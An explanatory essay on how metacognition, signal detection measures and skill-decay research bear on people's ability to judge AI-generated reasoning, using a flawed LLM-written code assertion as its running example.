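# Metacognition, skill decay and the ability to judge AI reasoning

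## What it takes to judge reasoning someone else produced

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as sensing that an argument is shaky, doubting a memory, or deciding to add up a column of numbers again. It has become more practically important since people began handing reasoning to AI systems, because they still have to decide whether to accept the result. That decision draws on skills that people develop through practice and can lose without it, and they may misjudge how skilled they are. The research comes from psychology laboratories, classrooms, aviation, medicine and, more recently, software development, which is a convenient first case.

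*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer, Juan, who needs a function that takes a list of numbers and a threshold and returns True if any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. Juan asks a large language model (an AI that writes text and code) for an assertion, a line of code that raises an error when the function behaves incorrectly. The model's assertion checks that if the function returns True, some pair of unequal numbers in the list is within the threshold.

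The assertion looks right but has two faults. It tests nothing when the function reports False, so a broken function that always reports False would pass. It also compares only unequal values, so it can reject a correct result. For the list 3, 3, 9 and a threshold of 0.5, True is correct because two entries are equal. But the assertion skips that pair, compares only 3 and 9, which are six apart, and raises an error. It should have skipped only comparisons of an entry with itself.

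Juan could ask the AI to explain the line in English. Suppose it answers that the line "makes sure that two different numbers in the list are closer than the threshold". Juan could easily accept this explanation and miss the fault, because "two different numbers" can mean two entries or two unequal values.

Programmers now face many such decisions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 202 developers, and 140 agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with AI-written code. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only a quarter of the 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line before running it.

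### Producing, evaluating and monitoring

Juan would have needed production skill to write the assertion alone. This is the ability to work out the reasoning or solve the problem oneself. Reviewing the AI's version takes evaluation skill, the ability to tell good reasoning from bad when someone or something else produced it. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) cites early research that suggested developers' work was shifting from writing code to reading, evaluating and repairing it, which is a shift from production skill to evaluation skill.

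How far the ability to evaluate reasoning depends on the ability to produce it is an open empirical question. If the dependence is weak, people can stop producing reasoning without losing the ability to judge it. Some engineers suspect the dependence is strong. When Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the AI model Claude, interviewed its own staff, some worried that the deeper skills needed for both writing and critiquing code would atrophy. In one anecdote that illustrates the worry, a security engineer there recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", a flaw that only someone with experience would recognise.

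Checking the AI's line is ordinary thinking, even though someone else produced the reasoning. Metacognition begins when Juan asks how far to trust the result of that check. Most later work uses the division Nelson and Narens (1990) gave in *Metamemory*, between an object-level, where the work happens (reading the code, remembering what a symbol does), and a meta-level, which holds a running model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level about how well the work is going. Control is the flow of information back down to the object-level, which starts, continues or stops the work.

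Control by itself provides no information. Juan can stop checking without learning whether his checking worked, so a good decision to stop depends on good monitoring. Nelson and Narens report that students told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it went on to recall 49%. Their decisions to stop studying were sensible given what they believed, but they had overestimated what they would recall.

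Fluency, the felt ease of taking something in, is a common source of such beliefs because people often mistake it for truth or understanding. AI systems produce a lot of easy reading, including reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer and that the user sees in full or as a summary. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trace can diverge from the computation that produced the answer. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) concludes that any explanation is one more output that somebody has to evaluate.

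### Measuring how well someone judges the machine

Discrimination is how well a judge tells correct outputs from incorrect ones, apart from any general tendency to accept or reject. If an AI gives 100 answers and 80 are right, a person who accepts all of them is right 80% of the time but shows no discrimination. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) object to studies that score only accuracy or agreement with the AI, because a person can score well by going along with a very accurate system without using any judgement. They call accepting a wrong output overreliance and rejecting a correct one under-reliance.

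Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with the problem of picking out faint signals from noise, gives a better measure. Treat a wrong answer as the signal. Flagging a wrong answer is then a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Flagging a right answer is a false alarm. Accepting a right answer bears the slightly awkward name of correct rejection, because the judge has correctly rejected the idea that something is amiss. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that the judge flags. Discrimination is then

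d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% about −1. Four imaginary judges of the same 100 answers show how d′ behaves.

| Judge | Wrong answers flagged (of 20) | Right answers flagged (of 80) | Correct verdicts (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
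| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80 | no finite value; no discrimination |
| Flags one answer in ten at random | 2 | 8 | 74 | 0 |
| Looks carefully | 16 | 16 | 80 | 1.68 |
| Looks carefully and is wary | 19 | 39 | 60 | 1.68 |

For the careful judge, d′ is z(0.80) − z(0.20) = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. This judge scores 80%, the same as the person who accepted everything, but misses 4 errors instead of 20. The wary judge has the same d′ but a much lower score, because they set a lower threshold for objecting. Whether that is unwise depends on how much harm a missed error does. The formula assumes that the judge's impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. If they do, changing the threshold doesn't change d′.

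Raw accuracy becomes a worse measure of how well someone judges AI reasoning as the AI improves. If the AI were right 98 times in 100, accepting everything would score 98%, while the careful judge, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, would still score 80%. Someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that careful reading does harm.

### Measuring how well someone judges themselves

Calibration is how closely a person's average confidence matches the share of their verdicts that are correct. For example, a person might judge 100 AI answers and rate their confidence in each verdict. If the ratings average 85% and 70 of the verdicts are correct, the person is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

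The same person may still know well which verdicts are weak. Suppose they were 95% confident in 60 verdicts and got 54 right, and 70% confident in the other 40 and got 16 right. Their average confidence is still 85% and their total correct is still 70, but rechecking the 40 less confident verdicts would cover 24 of the 30 mistakes. Psychologists use the term metacognitive sensitivity for how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Someone who put 85% on every verdict would have the same 15-point gap but no sensitivity, and rechecking 40 of their verdicts at random would cover about 12 mistakes.

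Sensitivity is the more useful of the two for deciding what to check again. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) explain why a single overall self-rating cannot measure it. If a programmer says "I catch most errors" and turns out not to, the gap may come from a habit of sounding confident or from a real inability to notice the errors, and researchers cannot tell which from one rating. They have to collect a confidence rating for each answer, as Fernandes and colleagues do with a slider after each problem.

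A person who judges at chance gets some verdicts right by luck and can't tell by introspection which ones those are. Metacognitive sensitivity therefore tends to fall as skill at the task falls, even in someone whose self-monitoring is as good as the remaining skill allows. Fleming and Lau recommend a corrected measure, metacognitive efficiency, which is meta-d′ divided by the person's actual d′. Meta-d′ is the level of d′ at which a perfect self-monitor would produce the confidence ratings that the person gave. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available for the judgment was lost by the time the person rated their confidence. If a study found that AI users were less able to spot their own mistakes, researchers would need to make this correction before attributing the result to poorer metacognition, since the users might simply have become worse at the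 task.

### Never formed, lost, or left unused

Suppose three programmers accept Juan's faulty assertion. Ines learned to program with an AI at hand and never had to work out why comparing values differs from comparing positions. Tom knew this well ten years ago but has since let the AI write his tests. Ruth could explain the fault if asked, but the line looked fine and she moved on.

Ines is a case of never-skilling, in which someone fails to form a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. Tom is a case of deskilling, in which someone loses a skill because a tool took over the work that used it. Skill decay is the broader term for losing a trained skill after not using it for some time, and Tom's skill would also have decayed if he had spent ten years gardening. Ruth has the skill and did not use it. All three engaged in cognitive offloading, which means using an outside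 aid to reduce the mental work of a task. Offloading is often harmless, as when someone uses a shopping list. Greengrass adds mis-skilling, in which people absorb faulty reasoning from an AI's errors and carry it into later work.

The distinction matters because Ines needs teaching, Tom needs practice, and Ruth needs a reason to check the AI's work. Yet what they produce with the AI may be identical, for a reason psychologists knew long before chatbots existed.

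Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as the relatively permanent change that supports later retention and transfer to new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or just after it. The two can move in opposite directions. In an experiment by Roediger and Karpicke that they review, people read short passages on topics such as sea otters, then either reread them or tried to recall them without feedback. Five minutes later, the rereaders remembered more. After two days, and again after a week, the people who had practised recall remembered more, even though their practice had re-exposed them only to the 70% or so of the passage they could recall. Participants had predicted the reverse. Research on movement skills, which is perhaps closer to AI help, shows a similar pattern. Physically guiding learners often reduces their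 errors during training, but active practice without guidance produces longer-lasting skill.

Good results with a tool running are performance in this sense, and they are weak evidence of what the user has learned or kept. An unaided test addresses this by measuring what a person can do after the tool has been removed. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) defines K₀ as a person's unaided capability before a period of AI use and K₁ as the same capability afterwards. The quantity of interest is the change, K₁ − K₀. The quality of the work done with the AI in between is a separate measure and cannot substitute for this change.

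Testing the programmers twice without the AI would do much to tell them apart. Tom's score starts high and falls. Ines's starts low and stays low, so the evidence has to come from comparable learners who trained without the AI and improved. Ruth does as well the second time as the first, and her failure appears only when someone compares what she can do alone with what she accepts from the AI.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a procedure that suits Ruth's case. A person answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. If they switch from a correct answer to the AI's incorrect one, they had the knowledge but followed the advice instead. The paper uses "over-reliance" only for this sequence, which is narrower than the usual meaning. When the first answer matches the advice, the result doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. Because the procedure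 makes people do the thinking that Ruth skipped, it probably undercounts cases like hers.

Often nobody took a K₀. Without one, if Tom's loss is severe enough, a single unaided test today cannot tell him from Ines, because neither can find the fault. Greengrass suggests watching how fast each of them learns. Memory researchers have found that people relearn forgotten material, even material they can no longer recall or recognise, faster than they learn new material, so Tom should learn faster than Ines. For professionals who work with AI, this is still a prediction.

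An exam in which people write code without help measures only their ability to produce it. To find out who can still judge reasoning, an examiner has to give people a mix of sound and flawed reasoning, with no AI to consult, and calculate d′, a measure of how well they tell the two apart.

Studies score their tests on different scales, so researchers often convert results to an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. It is unrelated to d′, despite the similar name. If people who practised with AI average 62 on an unaided exam, people who practised without it average 70, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 16, then d is 8 ÷ 16, or 0.5. With bell-shaped scores, about 69% of the people who practised without AI would score higher than the average AI user, though many AI users would still score above the other group's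 average. In two of the trials in Fan's review, people who had used AI help did worse on unaided tests, with effect sizes of about 0.4 and 0.7.

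## How handing over the thinking could weaken the judge

Someone who does worse on an unaided test has not necessarily become a worse judge of AI reasoning. The theory that connects the two is a chain of five claims:

1. Handing work to a machine takes away practice.
2. Skills fade without practice.
3. Judging reasoning draws on the same knowledge as producing it.
4. The cues people use to monitor themselves do not register the loss.
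5. People therefore check less, and get still less practice.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. For example, Tom, the programmer who let an AI write his tests, might feel his skill slipping and start practising again.

Much of the chain is decades older than chatbots. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where a computer runs the process and a human operator monitors it. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. By then the operator is out of practice, even though an abnormal situation demands more skill than a normal one.

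Bainbridge gives two reasons to expect trouble with knowledge in particular. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, which would explain Tom's decline. They also build this kind of knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked, which would explain the case of Ines, who learned to program with an AI at hand. Bainbridge reports a worry that the operators of her day were relying on skills from their years of manual control, and that later operators would not have those skills.

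### Losing practice without leaving the job

In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) expect AI assistants to damage skills more than autopilots do. An autopilot follows rules that programmers wrote, and typically hands control back when conditions leave the normal range. An AI assistant takes over part of the expert's thinking, such as recognising a pattern or choosing what to do next. They also cite retention studies in which mostly mental skills faded more than physical ones.

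Their most useful point is that people can stop practising part of a job while still doing the job. A surgeon could operate every day while software picks out the anatomical landmarks and suggests the instrument. A radiologist could read as many scans as ever but slowly get worse at telling two similar abnormalities apart.

How much practice people lose depends on what they hand over. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, give the example of a student with a maths problem, who might let the AI submit the answer, read through its solution, or ask only for a hint about how to begin. The student who asks for a hint still does most of the thinking. The group, which includes Macnamara, also doubts that the damage would spread to basic abilities such as working memory. Training on one mental task rarely improves these abilities in general, so a lack of practice may not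 erode them either, although they leave open the effects of decades of AI use or use from early childhood. The theory therefore predicts losses in the particular skills people hand over, and a study that found no change in general intelligence would not count against it.

### Whether judging needs the same knowledge

Bainbridge thought that people who monitor an automatic process need special training or displays to know what correct behaviour looks like. She saw a deeper problem in asking an operator to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better. The operator can't redo the computer's decisions at the same speed, and so can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task". Practice alone would not make it possible, because even a highly skilled operator can't keep up with the computer.

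The third claim is weak, though, for work that is much easier to check than to do. Someone who can't write a sorting program can see at a glance whether a short list is in alphabetical order. The engineers Anthropic interviewed tended to give Claude tasks of this sort, and one praised it for jobs "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".

It looks much stronger for Juan's assertion, where seeing the fault requires distinguishing equal values from identical entries, just as writing the line correctly would have. Kruger and Dunning make a more general version of the claim, arguing that people need the same competence to recognise good work as to do it.

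### Why people may not feel the loss

Tom may not notice his skills getting weaker, because people cannot inspect their own skills directly. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, argued that people infer what they know from cues, whereas some memory researchers have held that a person senses how strong a stored memory is. Intrinsic cues belong to the material, such as how hard an item looks. Extrinsic cues concern the conditions of learning, such as how many times the person has studied the item. Mnemonic cues come from the experience of doing the task, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind. Ackerman, in *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments*, writes that people cannot directly "read" the quality of their own thinking, so their self-judgments are only as accurate as the cues are informative.

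In Koriat's four experiments, people studied pairs of items and predicted which they would recall. An item's difficulty affected their predictions about as much as it affected their recall, but repetition and longer study time improved recall more than they predicted. If people underestimate how much practice helps, they may also underestimate how much they lose when they stop practicing.

*The subjective confidence in one's knowledge and judgements* (Koriat, 2012) describes an experiment in which learners predicted about the same recall whether they expected a test immediately, in a week or in a year. Their actual recall dropped with time. Koriat's explanation is that learners based their predictions on how easily they took in each item during study, which is the same whenever the test takes place. The learners knew that people forget, but they applied this belief only when reminded of it.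 Their predictions took the delay into account when researchers asked how many words they would forget, instead of how many they would recall. The experiment tested recently studied material, and a surgeon's sense of a skill built over twenty years may work differently.

In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, Koriat (2012) proposes that people choosing between two answers feel more confident when the considerations that come to mind more consistently favour their choice. Ten years ago, Tom would have had mixed thoughts about Juan's assertion, because the line looked right but he would also have thought of lists with repeated numbers. If he no longer thinks of repeated numbers, everything that comes to mind agrees with the AI, so according to this model, forgetting the objection could make him more confident.

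Koriat himself warns against making too much of misleading cues, because researchers often design experiments to bring them out. In ordinary life quick answers are usually right, since people retrieve well-learned material faster. But that link holds only when the speed comes from the person's own learning. When an AI supplies the answer, how easy it is to take in depends largely on how the AI wrote it. Without the AI, Tom would hesitate, get stuck and probably realise that he was rusty. So the fourth claim is most plausible while people are using the tool, and an unaided attempt should do a lot to correct their view of their own ability.

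### How an easy answer ends the effort

Koriat's account began with memory. In *Meta-Reasoning*, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) extend this kind of account to reasoning and also ask when people stop reasoning. They compare the process to a thermostat, with a feeling of certainty as the temperature and mental effort as the heating.

Their framework describes how a person works through a problem. Before starting, the person judges whether the problem is solvable, which influences whether they try it, seek help or give up. Often a first answer then comes to mind, along with a feeling of rightness, which is how correct that answer seems. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, most people first think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Most people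 still answer 10 cents, although most are able to work out the right answer.

Researchers study this by asking people for a quick first answer and a rating of how right it feels, then letting them reconsider. People whose first answer feels right spend little time rethinking it and rarely change it, while those whose answer feels less right think for longer and change it more often. But answers that come quickly feel right whether or not they are. Ruth fits this pattern, because she accepted Juan's assertion when the line looked fine and stopped thinking before she used what she knew.

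People who keep working on a problem update their confidence as they go, and according to Ackerman's diminishing criterion model, they also lower their standards. Early on, they give only answers they feel sure of, but as time passes they accept answers they are less sure of. Some end up giving answers with confidence as low as 20%, even when they could have said "I don't know". If the model carries over to AI, someone who turns to a chatbot after an hour of failure will accept a less convincing answer than they would have at the start.

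Most of this research concerns answers that people came up with themselves, so it doesn't directly show how they judge an AI's answers. Ackerman and Thompson review one experiment in which people judged solutions they hadn't produced. They saw a problem, such as an anagram or an equation, followed by a proposed solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. They accepted it more often, right or wrong, when it appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than when it appeared 150 or 300 milliseconds after. A clear, well-worded AI answer might have a similar effect because it is easy to read. That is a question for the experiments on explanations and reasoning traces.

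Monitoring their own thinking helps people catch some errors. They sometimes sense that they have made a mistake after giving a wrong answer. They also correctly feel less sure of problems that bring two conflicting answers to mind, which are harder. People can notice a conflict with the AI's answer only if they have their own, which they can get by trying the problem before asking the AI. If they read the AI's answer first, they may never produce one, and so may miss a warning that their own knowledge could have given them.

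### Good results as a misleading cue

Macnamara and colleagues argue that success can hide a loss of skill. People who give up an activity know that they have stopped, and may suspect that they are rusty. A surgeon with an AI assistant keeps operating with good results, and may take those results as evidence of sharp skills without asking how the operations would have gone without the assistant. When they made this argument in 2024, they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills, so it was a theory that still needed testing.

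Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, proposes a more explicit version, in which AI improves what people produce much more than what they understand. People raise their opinion of themselves roughly in line with what they produce, so their confidence rises more than their competence. Koch expects a smaller gap in people who have other evidence of their ability, such as expertise in the subject or outside feedback.

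*AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, seems to contradict this. It calls deskilling the most visible of the failures it discusses, because assessments that once showed competence will show the decline. Both can be right, since an examiner can see the loss by testing people without the tool and comparing the results with their earlier scores, but a surgeon may have neither the test nor the scores.

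Some survey evidence points the other way. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants' confidence that they could verify answers to difficult problems fell from 85.7% to 68.1% by the third round of questions. They may have noticed their skill declining, or they may have learned how hard AI answers are to check. A survey of confidence can't show whether their skill changed.

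### From less checking to less practice

The last claim makes the chain a loop. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring an automatic system effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. The classic remedy was to have them log readings, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An engineer at Anthropic described a similar drift with Google Maps. The engineer first used it only for unfamiliar routes, but eventually relied on it even for the daily commute, trusting that it had checked every option. The engineer now uses Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in much the same way.

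Each time people accept an answer without checking it, they miss a chance to use the knowledge that checking requires. If that knowledge fades, they think of fewer objections, the next answer looks better, and they check even less. A painful mistake or pride in the work could break this cycle. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators would switch the process to manual control on the night shift unless managers were present.

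People can also become weak judges without overestimating their skills. Gan and Gan's *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models an organisation that foresees the loss of skill and chooses how much practice to pay for. The better the automatic checker, the fewer extra errors each added unit of human skill catches while the checker works. Once the checker is good enough, the practice is no longer worth its cost.

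In their numerical illustration, an organisation with a mediocre checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With an excellent checker, it catches 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped routine practice. Staff in the second case could partly compensate by becoming more suspicious. If they flagged 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the failure, but their ability to tell flawed work from sound work (d′) would stay at about 0.86.

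Retraining takes time as well. If new training takes four periods to have an effect and 10% of skill disappears in each period, the organisation has to start with 1.372 times the skill it needs, since 1.372 × 0.9³ ≈ 1. Gan and Gan base these numbers on assumptions and do not offer them as estimates for any real workplace. The model is still useful for choosing remedies. Where people don't notice their skills fading, a test without AI might be enough to get them practising. An organisation that has already weighed the costs and benefits would need a reason to pay for that practice.

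### The case that little is lost

Opponents of the theory can accept that people will forget how to do some things by hand, since people have always thought with tools. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who proposed that the mind includes the tools that help a person think, and gives the example of ancestors who counted with notches in bone. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) describes building such hybrid systems of people and tools as part of basic human nature. On this view, testing people without AI is a bit like testing accountants without their ledgers. The result may be accurate, but it measures how people perform without their tools, and employers don't need them to work that way.

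Reviewing can also be a form of practice. A programmer who reviews an AI's work may see more code, and more ways of solving a problem, than they would have written themselves. Some engineers at Anthropic reported learning faster and doing good work outside their old specialities, and staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not otherwise have been done. Cash and colleagues cite early evidence that people who imitate AI output, or use AI for feedback, can do better later even without it. People can also maintain their judgement without doing all the old work. Gan and Gan point to medical education, where simulation with deliberate practice has produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills.

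Finally, losing a skill matters little if the tool is reliable and always available. Macnamara and colleagues concede that people may not need to keep a skill that AI performs almost perfectly in nearly all circumstances. In Gan and Gan's model, the better checker lowers the minimum total cost of errors and maintenance, even though it leaves staff less able to cope alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) judges that a person working with AI is often more capable than before. It calls the field evidence of weaker unaided performance thin and contested, and contrasts it with a large body of pooled research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite.

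This is a good case, but its two main arguments conflict. A more reliable AI makes losing a skill less harmful, but it also makes ordinary reviewing worse practice. Reviewing teaches people to find errors only if there are errors to find and the reviewers learn which ones they missed. If an AI is right 98 times in 100, a reviewer sees only two mistakes in 100 answers. A programmer may discover a missed error the next morning, when the program crashes, but someone who accepts a faulty argument in a policy memo may never find out. Exercises with planted errors could provide the missing practice, if someone funds them.

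A tool that is always available can still be wrong. When a tool goes offline, its users know they have to work without it, but a wrong answer from a working tool comes without warning. Macnamara and colleagues add that new problems keep arising in some fields, such as a virus with unfamiliar symptoms, and that an AI may have no suitable training data for them.

### What each view predicts

The two views differ on several things that researchers can measure.

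| Measurement | If handing over the thinking weakens the judge | If the skill shifts to reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the work unaided | Gets worse | May also get worse |
| Telling sound from flawed reasoning unaided (d′) | Gets worse, especially in people who hand over whole tasks | Holds steady or improves with reviewing experience |
| People's ratings of their own unaided skill | Stay high while the skill falls | Follow the skill, so people know when to practise |
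| Amount of checking over time | Falls even where the AI is often wrong | Falls where the AI is reliable and continues where it is not |
| Learners who have always had AI | Remain worse judges than people who trained without it | Catch up through reviewing |

Both views allow for a drop in what people can produce alone, so such a drop can't decide between them. The strongest evidence against the skill-shift view would be a falling d′ among people who review AI work every day and regularly learn what they missed. It would be equally strong evidence against the chain if people who could no longer do the work still caught the AI's errors as well as before.

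## How fast unused skills fade, and whether people notice

Researchers have studied the claim that skills fade without practice for longer than any other claim in the chain. Psychologists have tested it in much the same way since the early twentieth century. They teach people a task, test them at the end of training, and test them again after a period without practice. Results vary widely between experiments, so researchers also carry out meta-analyses, in which they convert the results of many studies to one scale and average them.

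The best-known review is *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), which collected 189 data points from 53 articles on adults who had learned something and then gone without practising it. It expresses the change between the end of training and a later test as an effect size, d, where a negative value means a loss. It reports that d went from about −0.01 just after training to −1.4 after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1.4 means that about 92 in every 100 newly trained people would do better than the average person who had gone that long without practice. The paper wrongly states that such a person performs at less than 92% of their earlier level. The d value shows where a person stands relative to a group, not how much of the skill remains.

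Their summary suggests a steady decline, but their detailed results do not show one. These averages exclude 11 data points as outliers.

| Time without practice | Data points | Average change (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
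| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

People seem to lose a lot of skill within a week, and after that there is no trend. Arthur and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 between the length of the gap and d across the eight rows, but it comes almost entirely from the three data points in the top row. Without them, the correlation is about −0.07. The bottom row also has only three data points, and its average shows a slightly smaller loss than the −1.4 in the summary.

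One problem is that each row contains different tasks. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) repeated the analysis with studies from the same period, but included only skills with a physical component. Accuracy on these fell by 0.13 standard deviations in the first week, compared with about 1 in the original analysis. Tatel suggests this is probably because the original included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people may forget within days.

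Another meta-analysis, which covered only training relevant to organisations, pooled 111 effects and found an average loss of 0.38. For gaps longer than a day, the losses ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, again with no clear linear relation to time. Tatel points out that the analysis included no gaps longer than 180 days.

### An estimate of the monthly loss

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is much larger, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It fits a line through all the studies instead of grouping them by length of gap, and the slope estimates how much people lose with each extra month. Accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month, while speed and scores that mix speed and accuracy each fall by 0.06. People lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, compared with about 11 months for mixed scores and 13 months for speed.

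Tatel explains the method in an earlier version of the analysis, with almost the same set of studies. The line for accuracy is roughly

d = −0.25 − 0.08 × months without practice

which gives −0.7 after six months and −1.2 after a year. In a bell-shaped group, someone who was average at the end of training would be at about the 24th percentile of the newly trained after six months and the 12th after a year.

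Earlier reviewers had described forgetting as a curve that drops steeply and then levels off. Tatel tried both curves and straight lines. The curves fitted no better for speed and mixed scores. They fitted better for accuracy, but they turned upwards in places, which would mean that people improved by going longer without practice. So Tatel kept the straight line.

Accuracy cannot keep falling along this line for long, though. The line predicts a loss of more than 2 standard deviations after two years, but training had improved accuracy by an average of only 1.49, so people would end up a good deal worse than before they started. Either the loss slows down at some point or the studies with long gaps involved unusual tasks, and there are too few of those studies to tell which. Of the 493 gaps in Tatel's main analysis, 44% were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year.

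Even within the first year, the monthly rate is an average over skills that fade at very different speeds. The length of the gap accounts for only about 14% of the real variation in the accuracy results. An employer could use the rate to decide roughly when to start worrying about a skill, but it would be a poor predictor of what a particular person can still do.

### What speeds or slows the loss

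Mental skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 for cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making, and 0.75 for physical tasks. The meta-analysis of organisational training also found the greatest losses on tasks that demanded moderate thinking and little physical work. People can rehearse a mental skill in their heads, which might slow the loss. But Arthur and colleagues counted rehearsal as practice and left out studies in which people rehearsed during the gap, so their figures describe people who had stopped thinking about the task altogether.

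Comparisons like these are easy to get wrong because one feature of a task tends to come with others. Closed-looped tasks, such as a preflight check, follow a fixed sequence with a definite end, while open-looped tasks, such as tracking a moving target, continue without a definite end. Earlier experiments had shown that people retain open-looped tasks better, but Arthur and colleagues found a greater loss for open-looped tasks (1.04) than for closed-looped ones (0.71). They suspect that the mix of tasks explains this result, because 85 of the 120 open-looped data points came from cognitive tasks, compared with 24 of the 58 closed-looped ones.

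Tatel had the same difficulty with complexity. People retained complex tasks better than simple ones, and real-world tasks better than laboratory tasks, at least when they were tested on accuracy. But the real-world tasks were also more complex, so it isn't clear whether the complexity or the real-world setting mattered. Tatel suggests that people retain complex tasks better because learning them takes more attention and effort.

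Arthur and colleagues found that accuracy declined three times as much as speed. Tatel's newer analysis found similar rates of decline, with no statistically significant difference between them. The two measures are also hard to separate, because people can go faster by accepting more errors. In studies that reported both, the two losses correlated at only 0.16. A programmer who still reviews code at the old pace could therefore be missing more problems than before.

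Overlearning, which means practising beyond the point of first getting something right, also affects how long a skill lasts. If a trainee needs ten attempts to do a task without error, five more attempts count as 50% overlearning. Earlier reviewers called overlearning the most important influence on retention, and a 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found a moderate benefit. Arthur and colleagues found little difference between degrees of overlearning, but only 30 of their data points included information about it, and the range was narrow.

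Most of the experiments behind the monthly rates taught people a new skill and stopped training them soon after they could do it. A surgeon or programmer with twenty years of practice has overlearned the basics and will probably lose them more slowly.

How and where people are tested can matter as much as the task. The average loss was 2.07 when the setting or procedure changed between training and the later test, compared with 0.94 when both stayed the same. This is the largest difference Arthur and colleagues found, although only four data points came from changed conditions. People may keep a skill but fail to use it in a setting that doesn't remind them of it.

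### Why a faded skill may come back quickly

In some of the earliest studies, researchers experimented on themselves. Tatel describes how Swift practised typewriting for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. Hill learned to type over five months of daily practice, then tested himself after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. These early learners usually could not match their old performance at first, but they relearned the skill in less time than they had taken to learn it.

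Psychologists use the term "savings" for the difference between the time someone took to learn a task and the time they take to relearn it. If someone took 20 hours to learn a task and 5 hours to relearn it, the savings are 15 hours, or 75%. Someone can score zero on a test of what they remember and still show large savings, so a failed test does not prove that they have forgotten everything.

Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed an explanation in 1992, which they called a new theory of disuse. They distinguish storage strength, which is how well a person has learned something, from retrieval strength, which is how easily the person can currently bring it to mind. A hotel guest's room number has high retrieval strength during the stay but little storage strength. A person may be unable to recall a childhood phone number but relearn it quickly, because its storage strength is still high. In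 their theory, storage strength never declines, but retrieval strength falls when people stop using what they know. Greater storage strength slows that fall and speeds up relearning. Practice also adds more storage strength when retrieval has become difficult, so trying to recall something after a long break can be especially useful.

A test measures only retrieval strength, so two people can get the same score even if one has learned the material better. Arthur and colleagues cite Bahrick, who found that people with earlier training retained more in the long term, even though everyone performed equally well at the end of the new training. The theory also gives a reason for the earlier prediction that Tom, who used to write his own tests, should relearn the skill faster than Ines learns it. A few days of writing tests by hand might bring back much of what he knew.

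People don't always relearn a skill quickly. Tatel cites research in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore soldiers' ability to operate a tank's gun or missile launcher. People also sometimes need a skill before they have had a chance to relearn it. Someone who hasn't ridden a bicycle for years can wobble for a few minutes without much harm, and will notice and correct the wobble. But a person giving CPR may not get a second attempt. A reviewer who accepts an AI's bad argument may not get one either, because there may be no sign that anything went wrong.

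Relearning during a test also makes decay hard to measure. Someone asked to putt a golf ball ten times may miss the first putt badly but recover the skill by the tenth, so an average of all ten understates how much they had lost. In Tatel's data, 378 of the 1,352 effect sizes showed people doing better after the gap than before it. Most of these gaps lasted a week or less, so the second test may have worked as another training session, but 122 were longer. Tatel concludes that the monthly decay rates may be too low.

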